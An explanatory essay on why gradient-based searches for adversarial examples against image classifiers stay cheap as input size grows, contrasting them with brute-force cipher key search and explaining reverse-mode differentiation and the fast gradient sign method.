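# Why gradient-based search for adversarial examples costs almost the same at any input dimension

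## Two searches compared: guessing a key and finding a damaging input change

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defences against such inputs, showed a picture of a tabby cat that a state-of-the-art model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says that this particular mistake is harmless, but he takes it as a sign of a weakness in machine-learning models generally. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that a thorough attack on an image model of reasonable size takes a minute or two of computing.

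The search takes surprisingly few steps given how many changes are possible. An image consists of thousands or hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the attacker can move each one slightly up or down. That allows far more combinations than there are keys in any common cipher, and cryptographers rely on the number of keys to keep attackers out. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it, whereas adding more numbers to an image hardly changes how many steps an attacker of an image model needs.

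### Models, losses and gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The length of that list is the input dimension, d. This research often uses pictures of two sizes. Those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. Those from the much larger ImageNet collection usually enter a model at 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528.

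Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. A forward pass runs the chain once from input to output and produces a probability for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number, computed from these probabilities, that measures how wrong the output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat at 88%, the loss is 0.13. If guacamole gets 99%, the cat gets at most 1%, so the loss is at least 4.6.

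The change that the attacker adds to the input is the perturbation, δ, a list of d numbers like the input itself. It has to be small, because otherwise the exercise is trivial: anyone can get the label guacamole by pasting in a photograph of guacamole. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, writes the condition down in *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy*. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within a ball of radius ε around x and the model gives the two different labels. Without a limit on the ball, he notes, every input has adversarial examples. (A stricter version compares the new label with the truth. For a picture that the model got right, and a change too small to alter what the picture shows, the two versions agree.)

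Two measures of the distance between an input and its altered version are common. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes every one by 0.01, the l-infinity norm is 0.01 whatever the size of the picture. The l2 norm is 0.01 times the square root of d, or 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.9 for an ImageNet one, so a comparison between pictures of different sizes depends on which norm is held fixed. The budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. Carlini describes one widespread choice as letting the attacker alter only the three lowest bits of each value. With eight bits per value, as in ordinary image files, that allows a change of less than 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

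The attacker looks for a change δ to the input x that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label and the norm of δ is at most ε.

The attacker uses the gradient, a list of d slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as one input value rises and the others stay fixed. A backward pass, which works through the network's arithmetic in reverse order from the loss to the input, computes all d slopes together. Engineers use the same method in training, where they take the slopes with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the slopes with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Carlini says in his talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He came from conventional security and found this surprising. Nobody can run gradient descent on a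 compiled C++ program to find its bugs, so people have to hunt for them one by one.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A query-only attacker, usually called "black-box" in the literature, can only submit inputs and look at outputs. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, sorts attacks of this kind into white-box and black-box. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, further separates black-box interfaces that return a confidence for each class from those that return only the winning class.

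### Guessing a key

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of bits. An attacker who has the scrambled message but no insight into the cipher can still try every key until one produces a sensible message. This is called exhaustive search, or brute force. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In January 1997 the company RSA began a series of contests to recover secret keys, including DES keys. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* recounts how the team that won the first DES contest set out to try every key, using computers spread across the internet. They took 96 days. The winners of the second contest took 41 days, and the winners of the third took 56 hours. In January 1999 the Electronic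 Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, combined a machine it had built to search for DES keys with a network of nearly 100,000 PCs. Together they took 22 hours and 15 minutes, and were testing 245 billion keys per second by the end (EFF 1999).

Tech Monitor reported that they found the key after trying 24% of the possibilities, which was somewhat lucky. At the same pace, trying every key would have taken about 93 hours, and an average search about 46.

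A 128-bit key, the minimum for the standard that was to succeed DES, has 72 more bits, which multiplies the work by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. With the same equipment and the same luck, the search would last about 10^19 years, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Better equipment would make little difference. The winning time fell by a factor of about a hundred in the two years between the first contest and the 1999 one, but seven more bits of key would have cancelled that gain.

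Against the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), an attacker can do little better than try every key. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first method for recovering a key of the full 128-bit version with less work than brute force. It takes 2^126.1 operations, about a quarter as many as brute force.

The avalanche effect prevents an attacker from improving a guessed key step by step. Cryptographers design a cipher so that flipping any one bit of the key flips each bit of the output with a probability of about one half. A key with 127 of its 128 bits correct therefore decrypts the message into noise that looks no different from the noise produced by a key with 64 correct bits, so the attacker cannot tell that the guess is close.

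No theorem guarantees this for AES. As Carlini explains in the Cognitive Revolution interview, its designers stacked many layers of scrambling and proved that known methods of attack would fail, but they had no general argument against future ones. Confidence in AES rests on about twenty-five years of failed attempts by very good people to break it, which seems to me about as strong as evidence from failed attempts gets.

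### Large searches that are easy

It would be natural to conclude that a huge number of candidates makes a search hard. It doesn't, and ciphers themselves supply the counterexample.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another letter, the same one throughout the message. The key is a reordering of the 26 letters, so there are 26! possible keys, about 2^88, which is more than five billion times as many as DES has. A machine testing 245 billion keys per second would take about fifty million years to try them all, but people solve these ciphers by hand as puzzles.

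They can do so because a partly right key gives partly readable text. A program can start from any key, swap two letters in it, decrypt the message, and score the result by how common its letter pairs are in ordinary English. It keeps the swap if the score goes up and undoes it otherwise. There are 325 possible swaps, and at most 25 well-chosen ones turn any key into any other. So if the score always identified the right swap, 25 × 325 = 8,125 trial decryptions would be enough. Real searches can need more, because a short message gives an unreliable score and the program can get stuck on a wrong key that no single swap improves. It then starts again from another key. Even with many restarts, it tries only a tiny fraction of the 2^88 keys.

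Password guessing shows the same difference with simpler arithmetic. There are 26^8 possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, about 2 × 10^11. An attacker has to work through them if the login program only accepts or refuses each guess. If the program also reveals when each letter is correct, the attacker can find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 guesses per letter and 208 in total. Adding a letter to the password multiplies the number of combinations by 26, but adds at most 26 guesses to the letter-by-letter search.

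These attackers have graded feedback, meaning information that one wrong guess is closer to success than another. With it, an attacker can work out parts of the answer more or less separately, so the amounts of work for the parts add up instead of multiplying. The avalanche effect is a way to prevent this feedback.

### Counting perturbations

In the most naive search for a perturbation, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε tries every way of adding or subtracting ε at each value of the picture. This gives 2^3,072 candidates for a CIFAR-10 picture, a number with 925 digits, and 2^150,528 for an ImageNet picture, a number with more than 45,000 digits. These counts exclude perturbations that change some values by less than ε.

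The comparison with keys is not quite fair, because a cipher has one right key, whereas a picture may have a great many damaging perturbations. If one candidate in a hundred worked, a few hundred random tries would be enough, and nobody would need gradients. In practice, according to Carlini, random tries mostly fail. Starting from a correctly classified picture, one can move a long way in a random direction before the label changes, even though the nearest class boundary is very close in some other direction. In one dimension an attacker could find that direction by trying left and then right, but in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly useless. Carlini says this is an intuition from long practice, not a proof. Evans made a similar point in his 2018 talk, saying that two-dimensional sketches show a few samples near a boundary, while in thousands of dimensions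 every sample is close to a boundary and to nearly every class. Almost any picture therefore has damaging perturbations nearby, but they are very rare among the candidates.

Whether that makes them hard to find depends on the feedback the attacker gets. An attacker who saw only the label could not tell most wrong guesses apart, because the label stays "cat" until it flips. The loss, however, changes even when an attack fails. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 88% to 87%, the loss changes slightly, and the attacker can tell that the perturbation helped. Carlini says any automated attack needs an objective that changes smoothly between failure and success, rather than one that is only ever 0 or 1. In this respect, an image classifier is much more like the substitution cipher than like AES.

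With only graded feedback, the attacker can treat the picture like the leaky password, changing one value, running the model, checking whether the loss went up, and moving on to the next value. Going through every value of an ImageNet picture once takes about 150,000 forward passes. Without graded feedback, the search is exponential in d, at 2^150,528, so this is far fewer, but the number of passes still grows in proportion to d. The gradient removes that growth because one backward pass gives the slopes for all the values together, so the number of passes stays roughly constant as d increases.

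### What counts as a break

In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compares cryptography, computer systems security and machine learning by the success rate each field allows an attacker and the rate at which it considers a system broken. He credits the comparison to Evans, who presented a version of it in his 2018 keynote. In cryptography, the allowed rate is 2^-128, and a cipher counts as broken at 2^-127. For computer systems security, the rates are 2^-32 and 2^-20. For machine learning, they are 2^-1 and 2^0, which means that a defence that stops half of all attacks is respectable, and it counts as broken when every attack succeeds.

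The cryptographers' standard is so strict because, as Carlini explains in the interview, attacks only get better. An attack needing 2^127 operations could not finish in the lifetime of the universe any more than one needing 2^128. But an unexpected factor of two is a sign that somebody has understood something about the cipher, and next year's attack may be faster by a factor of a thousand.

The machine-learning figures are rough but reasonable. According to Carlini, the best defences for image classifiers keep 50 to 70% accuracy under the type of attack they were built for. At 70% accuracy, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed at least once (the chance is 76% if the attempts are independent). Many defences do far worse. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini reports on 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. He and his co-authors broke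 all of them, reducing accuracy to roughly zero.

I would not use this comparison to measure how much computation each search takes, though, because 2^-128 is the chance that a single guess hits the key, while one half is the share of pictures on which an attack succeeds after perhaps hundreds of gradient steps. The gap would look different if both were in the same units. The comparison does show how the two fields' standards differ, since cryptographers give up on a design over a loss of security that machine-learning researchers would hardly be able to detect.

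Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, points out that the design of AES took less than six years to become "basically perfect", while after more than six years of work on adversarial examples researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He remarks elsewhere that a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas a model has to be useful first, which partly explains why classifier designers don't just copy cryptographers. A classifier with an avalanche effect would give unrelated labels to two photographs of the same cat taken a second apart. It is supposed to treat similar inputs similarly, and a function that does so tends to change gradually as its input changes. This gradual change gives the attacker feedback, and it comes from much the same property that makes the model useful.

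### The claim as three premises

The explanation for the cheapness of gradient-based attacks can now be stated as three premises.

1. **A gradient is cheap at any d.** One backward pass yields all the slopes, for a small multiple of the cost of a forward pass.
2. **It points in a damaging direction.** Following the slopes within a small budget raises the loss a lot, because the move collects some effect from every input value.
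3. **Few steps suffice.** The attacker reaches a wrong label after a modest number of gradients, and that number does not climb with d.

These premises are claims about the networks people actually train, not laws of mathematics. Some functions have slopes that carry no information about where the answer lies, and worst-case bounds on search over arbitrary functions grow with the dimension.

The phrase "nearly independent of input dimension" refers to the number of passes; each pass still takes more computation on a larger input. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and a network that applies the same filters at every position does about 49 times as much arithmetic to process it. If the attacker needs the same number of passes for both, the total computation grows about 49-fold, while the naive list of candidates grows by a factor of 2^147,456.

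Evans reports early iteration counts for a well-known white-box attack that computes one gradient per iteration. Each run aimed for the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The attack took 566 iterations on average on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a d of 784, and 82 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with about four times as many input values. The classifiers differed and so did the budgets (an l2 norm of 3 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension or show that larger inputs need fewer steps. But if the number of iterations grew with dimension the way key guessing grows with key length, CIFAR-10 would have taken more iterations than MNIST.

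## What it costs to compute one gradient

An attacker can compute all 150,528 slopes for an ImageNet picture with a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass. This should be surprising, because the obvious method takes about one run of the model per slope.

### One slope at a time

The obvious way to compute a gradient is finite differences, which means changing one input value at a time and running the model again. The change in the loss divided by the change in the value gives the slope. Each slope needs its own run, and all of them share one run on the unchanged picture, so a gradient for an input with d values takes d + 1 forward passes, or 150,529 for an ImageNet picture. The slopes are also only approximate, because the loss curves slightly over even a small change. If the attacker makes the change small enough to avoid that, rounding errors start to dominate the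 result.

In 1982, the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe wrote that, with some care, evaluating a function of n variables together with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as evaluating the function alone. He called it a "common misconception" that the ratio is about n + 1 (quoted in Griewank, 2012, *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*).

Forward-mode differentiation removes the approximation but still needs many passes. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and calculus has an exact rule for the slope of each one. A program can therefore pick one input value and compute, at every stage, both the intermediate result and the rate at which that result changes with the chosen value. At the end it has the exact slope of the loss for that input value. It has to start again for the next one, so a full gradient takes d passes, each requiring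 somewhat more computation than an ordinary pass.

Reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind the backward pass, uses the same rules but starts from the loss. *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-Calculus with Linear Negation* (Brunel, Mazza and Pagani, 2019) compares it with forward mode for a program with n inputs and m outputs. The amount of computation grows as n times the program's size in forward mode and as m times its size in reverse mode. The attacker's loss is a single number, so m is 1, the best case for reverse mode. Computing a separate gradient for each of 1,000 class probabilities would take 1,000 backward passes.

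### Reverse mode by hand

Take the function f = ((x₁x₂ + x₃)x₄)² at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₃ = −4, x₄ = 5. A program computes it in four operations and stores each result:

- a = x₁ × x₂ = 6
- b = a + x₃ = 2
- c = b × x₄ = 10
- f = c × c = 100

The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse order. At each one, it computes how fast f changes with that operation's inputs.

1. In f = c × c, the number c enters twice. Each entry contributes a slope of 10, so the slope of f with respect to c is 20.
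2. In c = b × x₄, a small rise in b raises c by five times as much, because x₄ is 5. The slope for b is therefore 20 × 5 = 100. In the same way, the slope for x₄ is 20 × 2 = 40.
3. In b = a + x₃, a rise in either number raises b by the same amount, so a and x₃ both have a slope of 100.
4. In a = x₁ × x₂, the slope for x₁ is 100 × 3 = 300 and the slope for x₂ is 100 × 2 = 200.

The gradient is (300, 200, 100, 40). As a finite-difference check, raising x₁ to 2.001 gives f = 100.300225, a slope of about 300.2.

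The slopes for x₁, x₂ and x₃ all contain the product 20 × 5. The backward pass computes it once, at step 2, and reuses it, whereas finite differences and forward mode would repeat that part of the chain for every input. Each multiplication in the backward pass also uses a value stored during the forward pass. Together, the two passes take nine operations, four forward and five backward. Finite differences would run the function five times, which takes 20 operations before any subtracting and dividing.

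With four inputs the saving is modest, but it grows with the number of inputs. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026), a survey of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates this with the product of n numbers. The slope for each number is the product of all the others. For 150,528 numbers, computing each of those products separately would take about 2.3 × 10^10 multiplications. Reverse mode computes all the slopes and the original product with fewer than 500,000. A programmer could match this by storing the running products from the left and from the right, but the survey points out that reverse mode arrives at such a procedure automatically.

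### Why the ratio has a ceiling

Baur and Strassen (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* that if a program computes a function by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, another program can compute the function and all its partial derivatives with at most four times as many operations. This bound does not depend on the number of inputs. Andreas Griewank calls the general rule the cheap gradient principle. His textbook with Andrea Walther is the standard reference, and people usually quote the factor as five.

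The proof counts the work for each operation in the program separately. For a multiplication, u × v, the forward pass uses one operation. The backward pass multiplies the slope for the product by v to get u's share and by u to get v's share. It then adds each share to whatever has already accumulated for that variable from other parts of the program. With these two multiplications and at most two additions, the two passes use at most five operations, compared with one for evaluating the function alone. An addition takes fewer because its slope passes back unchanged.

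Computing a gradient handles each operation once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. If no operation takes more than five times its original work, the whole program takes at most five times its original work. A function with more inputs usually has more operations, but the work per operation stays the same.

In the lecture notes *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, Kakade extends the argument to functions such as sines and exponentials, assuming that computing each function's slope takes at most about five times as much work as computing its value. It often takes much less. For example, the slope of the exponential is the exponential itself, which the program has already computed.

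Sources give different values for the constant. Kakade's notes and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) both attribute a factor of five to Baur and Strassen, whose own figure for all operations is four. Baur and Strassen save about one addition per operation because the first contribution to each derivative doesn't have to be added to anything. Their better-known factor of three counts only multiplications and divisions that involve no constant, and Gasnikov and colleagues warn against comparing it with a count of all operations. The choice among these figures hardly matters to an attacker, since all of them are far smaller than 150,529.

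The theorem requires the program to consist of operations whose slopes take little computation. Gasnikov and colleagues give examples of functions that may not meet this condition, such as one that calls an outside software package or gets its value from a physical measurement. The backward pass then has no chain of operations to go through. An attacker who can only query the model is in the same position and has to estimate slopes from outputs. A neural network whose weights the attacker holds meets the condition, since it consists of multiplications, additions and a few standard functions.

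This efficiency is also limited to first derivatives. A full table of second derivatives, which describes how every slope changes with every input value, has d² entries. By the standard bounds, computing it takes about d times as much work as evaluating the function. For an ImageNet picture, that means 2.3 × 10^10 entries and the work of some 150,000 passes. Gasnikov and colleagues see this as the reason first-order methods became the main tool for problems with very many variables, and it is presumably why the usual attacks are first-order too.

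### A layer with 150,528 inputs

The simplest part of a neural network is a dense layer, in which each unit multiplies every input value by a separate weight and adds up the results. If an ImageNet picture with 150,528 input values enters a dense layer of 1,000 units, the layer has 150,528 × 1,000 weights, or about 150 million. The forward pass does one multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) for each weight.

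When the backward pass reaches this layer, the program already has the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 1,000 units. Each input value affects the loss through all of them, so the program computes the input's slope by multiplying each unit's slope by the connecting weight and adding the products. This takes 1,000 multiply-adds for each of the 150,528 inputs, or about 150 million in total, the same as the forward pass, because each pass uses every weight once. Finite differences would need 150,529 forward passes through the layer, or about 2 × 10^13 multiply-adds, roughly 75,000 times as many as the forward and backward pass together.

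With a second layer, the order of the calculation greatly affects how much work it takes. Suppose the 1,000 units feed another dense layer of 1,000 units, and the loss depends on those. The chain rule gives the gradient as a product of three tables of slopes: a single row of 1,000 for the loss, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 for the second layer, and a table of 1,000 by 150,528 for the first. Any order of multiplication gives the same answer, but starting from the input end means multiplying the two large tables together, which takes about 1.5 × 10^11 multiply-adds. Starting from the loss takes one million for the second layer and 150 million for the first, because each step multiplies a single row by a table.

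### What training computes and the attacker can skip

Published figures for the backward pass are usually higher than this because they describe training. At each layer, training computes gradients for the layer's weights as well as the gradients passed back to the previous layer. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016), each takes as much computation as the forward pass. The backward pass in training therefore takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, and a full training step takes three times as much.

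Other estimates are similar. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organisation, derived the ratio of backward to forward operations from the equations and checked it with profiling software. They found it lies between 1:1 and 3:1 and is close to 2:1 for deep networks trained on large batches, though they warn that the profiler miscounts some operations. *Kitsune* (2025), a paper on running neural networks faster on graphics processors, measured time instead and also found that the backward pass took about twice as long as the forward pass. *Pagoda* (2025), which models the computation done on small devices, estimates that training takes three times as many operations as ordinary use, but notes that this may not hold for every architecture.

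The attacker doesn't need the gradients with respect to the weights. Skipping them halves the computation in the backward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about as much computation as two forward passes. This figure is an inference from the layer-by-layer counts, since the published ratios are all for training.

In Epoch AI's analysis of training, the first layer's backward pass takes as much compute as its forward pass, a ratio of 1:1. There is no earlier layer to pass slopes to, so training doesn't use the slopes for the picture, which are the ones an attacker needs. One of the test networks fed 224 by 224 colour pictures straight into a dense layer of 4,096 units, followed by much smaller layers. Nearly all its weights were in that first layer, and on large batches the network's overall ratio approached 1:1. An attacker on this network would replace the first layer's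 weight slopes with the input slopes, which take the same amount of compute.

The ratio goes back up from about 1:1 to 2:1 in attention, the operation with which transformer networks compare different parts of an input. In attention, the network multiplies together two tables that it has computed from the picture. Neither consists of weights, so the attacker needs slopes for both. Calculating the slopes for each table takes as much computation as the original product, by the formulas in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

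Some convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, may also take more computation in the backward pass than in the forward pass. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) bases its count for the forward pass on the size of the layer's output, but its count for the gradient with respect to the layer's input on the size of that input. By this count, a layer that halves the picture's height and width takes four times as much computation backward as forward. Software that skips multiplications by zero can avoid the extra work, because each multiplication in the forward pass has only one counterpart in the backward pass. Either way, the ratio of backward to forward computation depends on the layer's design and stays the same as the picture gets larger.

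### Networks with kinks

Most image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), sometimes millions of them. Baur and Strassen's theorem does not apply to this operation, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, but it has no slope at zero, where the graph has a kink.

*Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) covered programs with kinks only if they met an extra condition, which can be hard to check. In *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2023) removed the need for that condition for practically all programs used in machine learning. They proved that, for programs built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and ReLUs, a reverse-mode gradient takes at most five times as much computation as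 the function, with any number of inputs. The factor for a ReLU alone is three, so kinks are among the operations with lower factors.

Reverse mode can return the wrong slope at a kink. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where a common convention sets its slope to 0. The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t for every t, so its slope is 1 everywhere. With this convention, reverse mode gives the correct slope at every point except t = 0, where it gives 0.

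Bolte and colleagues show that the computed result equals the true gradient almost everywhere, so an input chosen at random from a continuous range has no chance of landing on an exception. More faithful treatments of kinks require much more computation. For the Clarke subdifferential, the standard way to generalise slopes to functions with kinks, the overhead of the best known methods grows in proportion to d. Finding two different elements of it is NP-hard even for simple ReLU programs, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. An attacker has little reason to use these treatments, because a wrong slope at an isolated point wastes at most one step.

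### Memory

Reverse mode is fast, but it uses more memory. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer, but reverse mode stores them for use in the backward pass. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the program. Gasnikov and colleagues call this the bottleneck in training large networks.

Computing a gradient takes less memory for an attacker than for training. In a dense layer, the gradient with respect to the inputs depends only on the weights and the gradient passed back from the layer's outputs. The layer's input values are needed only for the weight gradients, which the attacker doesn't compute. A ReLU needs only one stored bit per unit, recording whether its input was positive. Attention does require stored values because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which is also why it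 requires extra computation. The attacker can also work on one image at a time, while training usually processes a large batch at once.

Someone who still runs out of memory can use checkpointing, storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. In a network of 100 equal layers, a program might store the output of every tenth layer. During the backward pass it recomputes ten layers at a time, so it never holds more than about 20 layers of values instead of 100. This adds roughly one extra forward pass of computation. Griewank (1992) extended the idea in *Achieving Logarithmic Growth Of Temporal And Spatial Complexity In Reverse Automatic Differentiation*, with a scheme in which the extra memory and the extra time both grow only as the logarithm of the program's length.

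### Larger pictures

All these factors are multiples of the compute for a forward pass, which in a convolutional network grows roughly with the number of pixels. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels does 36,864 multiply-adds at each position, which comes to about 38 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.85 billion for an ImageNet image.

The computation needed for attention grows faster than the number of pixels. An image transformer typically cuts the picture into square patches and, in the plain version, compares every patch with every other. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture has 196 patches and 38,416 pairs. Doubling the height and width gives four times as many pixels and patches (784), but 16 times as many pairs (614,656). The rest of the network handles each patch separately, so its computation grows only fourfold. The total therefore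 grows by a factor between 4 and 16, and the factor for each doubling moves closer to 16 as pictures get larger.

The model's owner faces the same growth in computation every time the model classifies a picture. Anyone with enough computing power to run a model on large pictures can therefore compute a gradient at the same resolution, which takes as much computation as two or three such runs.

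## Why one gradient step gathers effect from every input value

A cheap gradient helps the attacker only if a small step along it does a lot of damage. Each slope describes the effect of changing one input value alone, but the attacker wants to change them all together. The simplest prediction adds up the separate effects:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g is the gradient, and the sum is usually written g·δ. This first-order approximation is exact for a linear function, whose slopes never change, and accurate for any smooth function over a short enough distance. Neural networks are not exactly linear over the distances attackers use, as Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, but the calculation is easiest to follow if we assume for now that they are.

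### The best way to spend a budget

Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker may change every input value by up to ε. Each term in the sum involves only one input value, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The attacker gains the most by adding ε where the slope is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its slope, so the total gain is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient (the sum of those sizes).

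If an input has four values whose slopes are 3, −1, 0.5 and −2, and each value can change by at most 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). It raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.65.

An l2 budget limits the straight-line length of the perturbation, so a larger change to one value leaves less for the others. The attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its slope, which means moving along the gradient. The gain is then ε times the gradient's l2 norm. The perturbation above has a length of 0.2. A step of the same length along the gradient is roughly (0.16, −0.05, 0.03, −0.11), with a gain of about 0.75. That is slightly more than the earlier 0.65, but the step changes the first value by more than the l-infinity budget allowed.

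In both cases the best gain is ε times the size of the gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. This size is how much the loss rises per unit of budget when the attacker uses the budget optimally. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that for an lp budget, the gain is ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

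By this rule, an attacker with an l1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, should put the whole change into the value with the steepest slope. With a total of 0.1 in the example, this gains 0.3 and leaves the other three values unchanged. Under an l-infinity budget, changing one value uses up none of the allowance for the others, so a step can gather effect from every input value.

### The fast gradient sign method

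Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too linear. At the time, people guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

They started with a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the right direction changes the output by εmn. The l-infinity norm of the perturbation is ε for any n, but its effect grows with n, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. (The argument holds m fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows, which slows the growth without stopping it.)

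The cat picture from Carlini's talk shows how small each input value's effect can be. Lowering the probability of "cat" from 88% to 50%, which is enough to change the label if one other class gets all the rest, raises the loss by 0.57. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that increase is less than four millionths per value.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each slope, and adds ε times that sign to the corresponding input value. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging perturbation within the l-infinity budget. The attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression model classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

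For deeper networks the method is only an approximation, but it worked nearly as well. On MNIST, a maxout network (a network built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. The MNIST attacks used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice because each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a person can still read the digits. Their ImageNet example changed each value by much less, only the equivalent of the lowest of its eight bits.

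These error rates are good evidence for the second premise, since the attacker took one step and had no chance to correct it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) also proves that one step is almost always enough in a simplified case, networks with two layers and random weights.

### Choosing the signs at random

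An attacker without the gradient could add or subtract ε at random for each input value. About half the signs would be wrong, so most of the effects would cancel.

Suppose all the slopes have the same size, and count the effect of one correct sign as one unit. The best perturbation gains d units, while a random one gains nothing on average and typically lands about √d units above or below zero, like the surplus of heads over tails in d coin tosses. For an ImageNet picture, that is about 388 units out of a possible 150,528. In the cat example, where the best perturbation lowers the probability from 88% to 50%, a typical random one moves it to 87.9% or 88.1%.

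An attacker who keeps tossing coins will occasionally do better. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random numbers, limits how often. The chance that random signs reach at least a fraction r of the best gain is at most

exp(−r²d/2)

To reach half of the best gain, a random guess must get three quarters of the signs right. For an ImageNet picture, the chance of this is at most about 10^-8172, comparable to guessing a key of about 27,000 bits in one try. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the comparable key has 554 bits, which is still far too long for any search to find.

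Real slopes differ in size, which helps the random attacker. If one slope were much larger than all the others together, a single coin toss would decide the outcome. The bound still holds for unequal slopes if one replaces d with the squared ratio of the gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm. This value equals d when all the slopes have the same size, and falls to 1 when only one is nonzero. For slopes that follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 0.64d, which lowers the two key lengths to about 17,000 and 350 bits. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, found that slope sizes in the networks they attacked were fairly concentrated, so the equal-slope calculation is probably close.

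Random noise is also a poor way to train a model to resist attacks, because it rarely contains a damaging perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits after randomly adding ε to or subtracting it from each pixel. The fast gradient sign method still fooled the network on 86.2% of digits, barely below the 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on perturbations from the attack reduced this to 17.9%.

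### When random guessing works too

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of r = 1/2. If the loss is linear, r is the smallest budget with which a gradient attack succeeds, divided by the attacker's budget. An attacker with twice the necessary budget needs half of the best gain, and one with a hundred times the necessary budget needs 1%.

This table converts the bound into the length of a key that would be equally hard to guess in one try, again with equal slopes.

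| Share of the best gain needed (r) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 bits | 11 bits |
| 3% | 2 bits | 98 bits |
| 10% | 22 bits | 1,086 bits |
| 50% | 554 bits | 27,146 bits |

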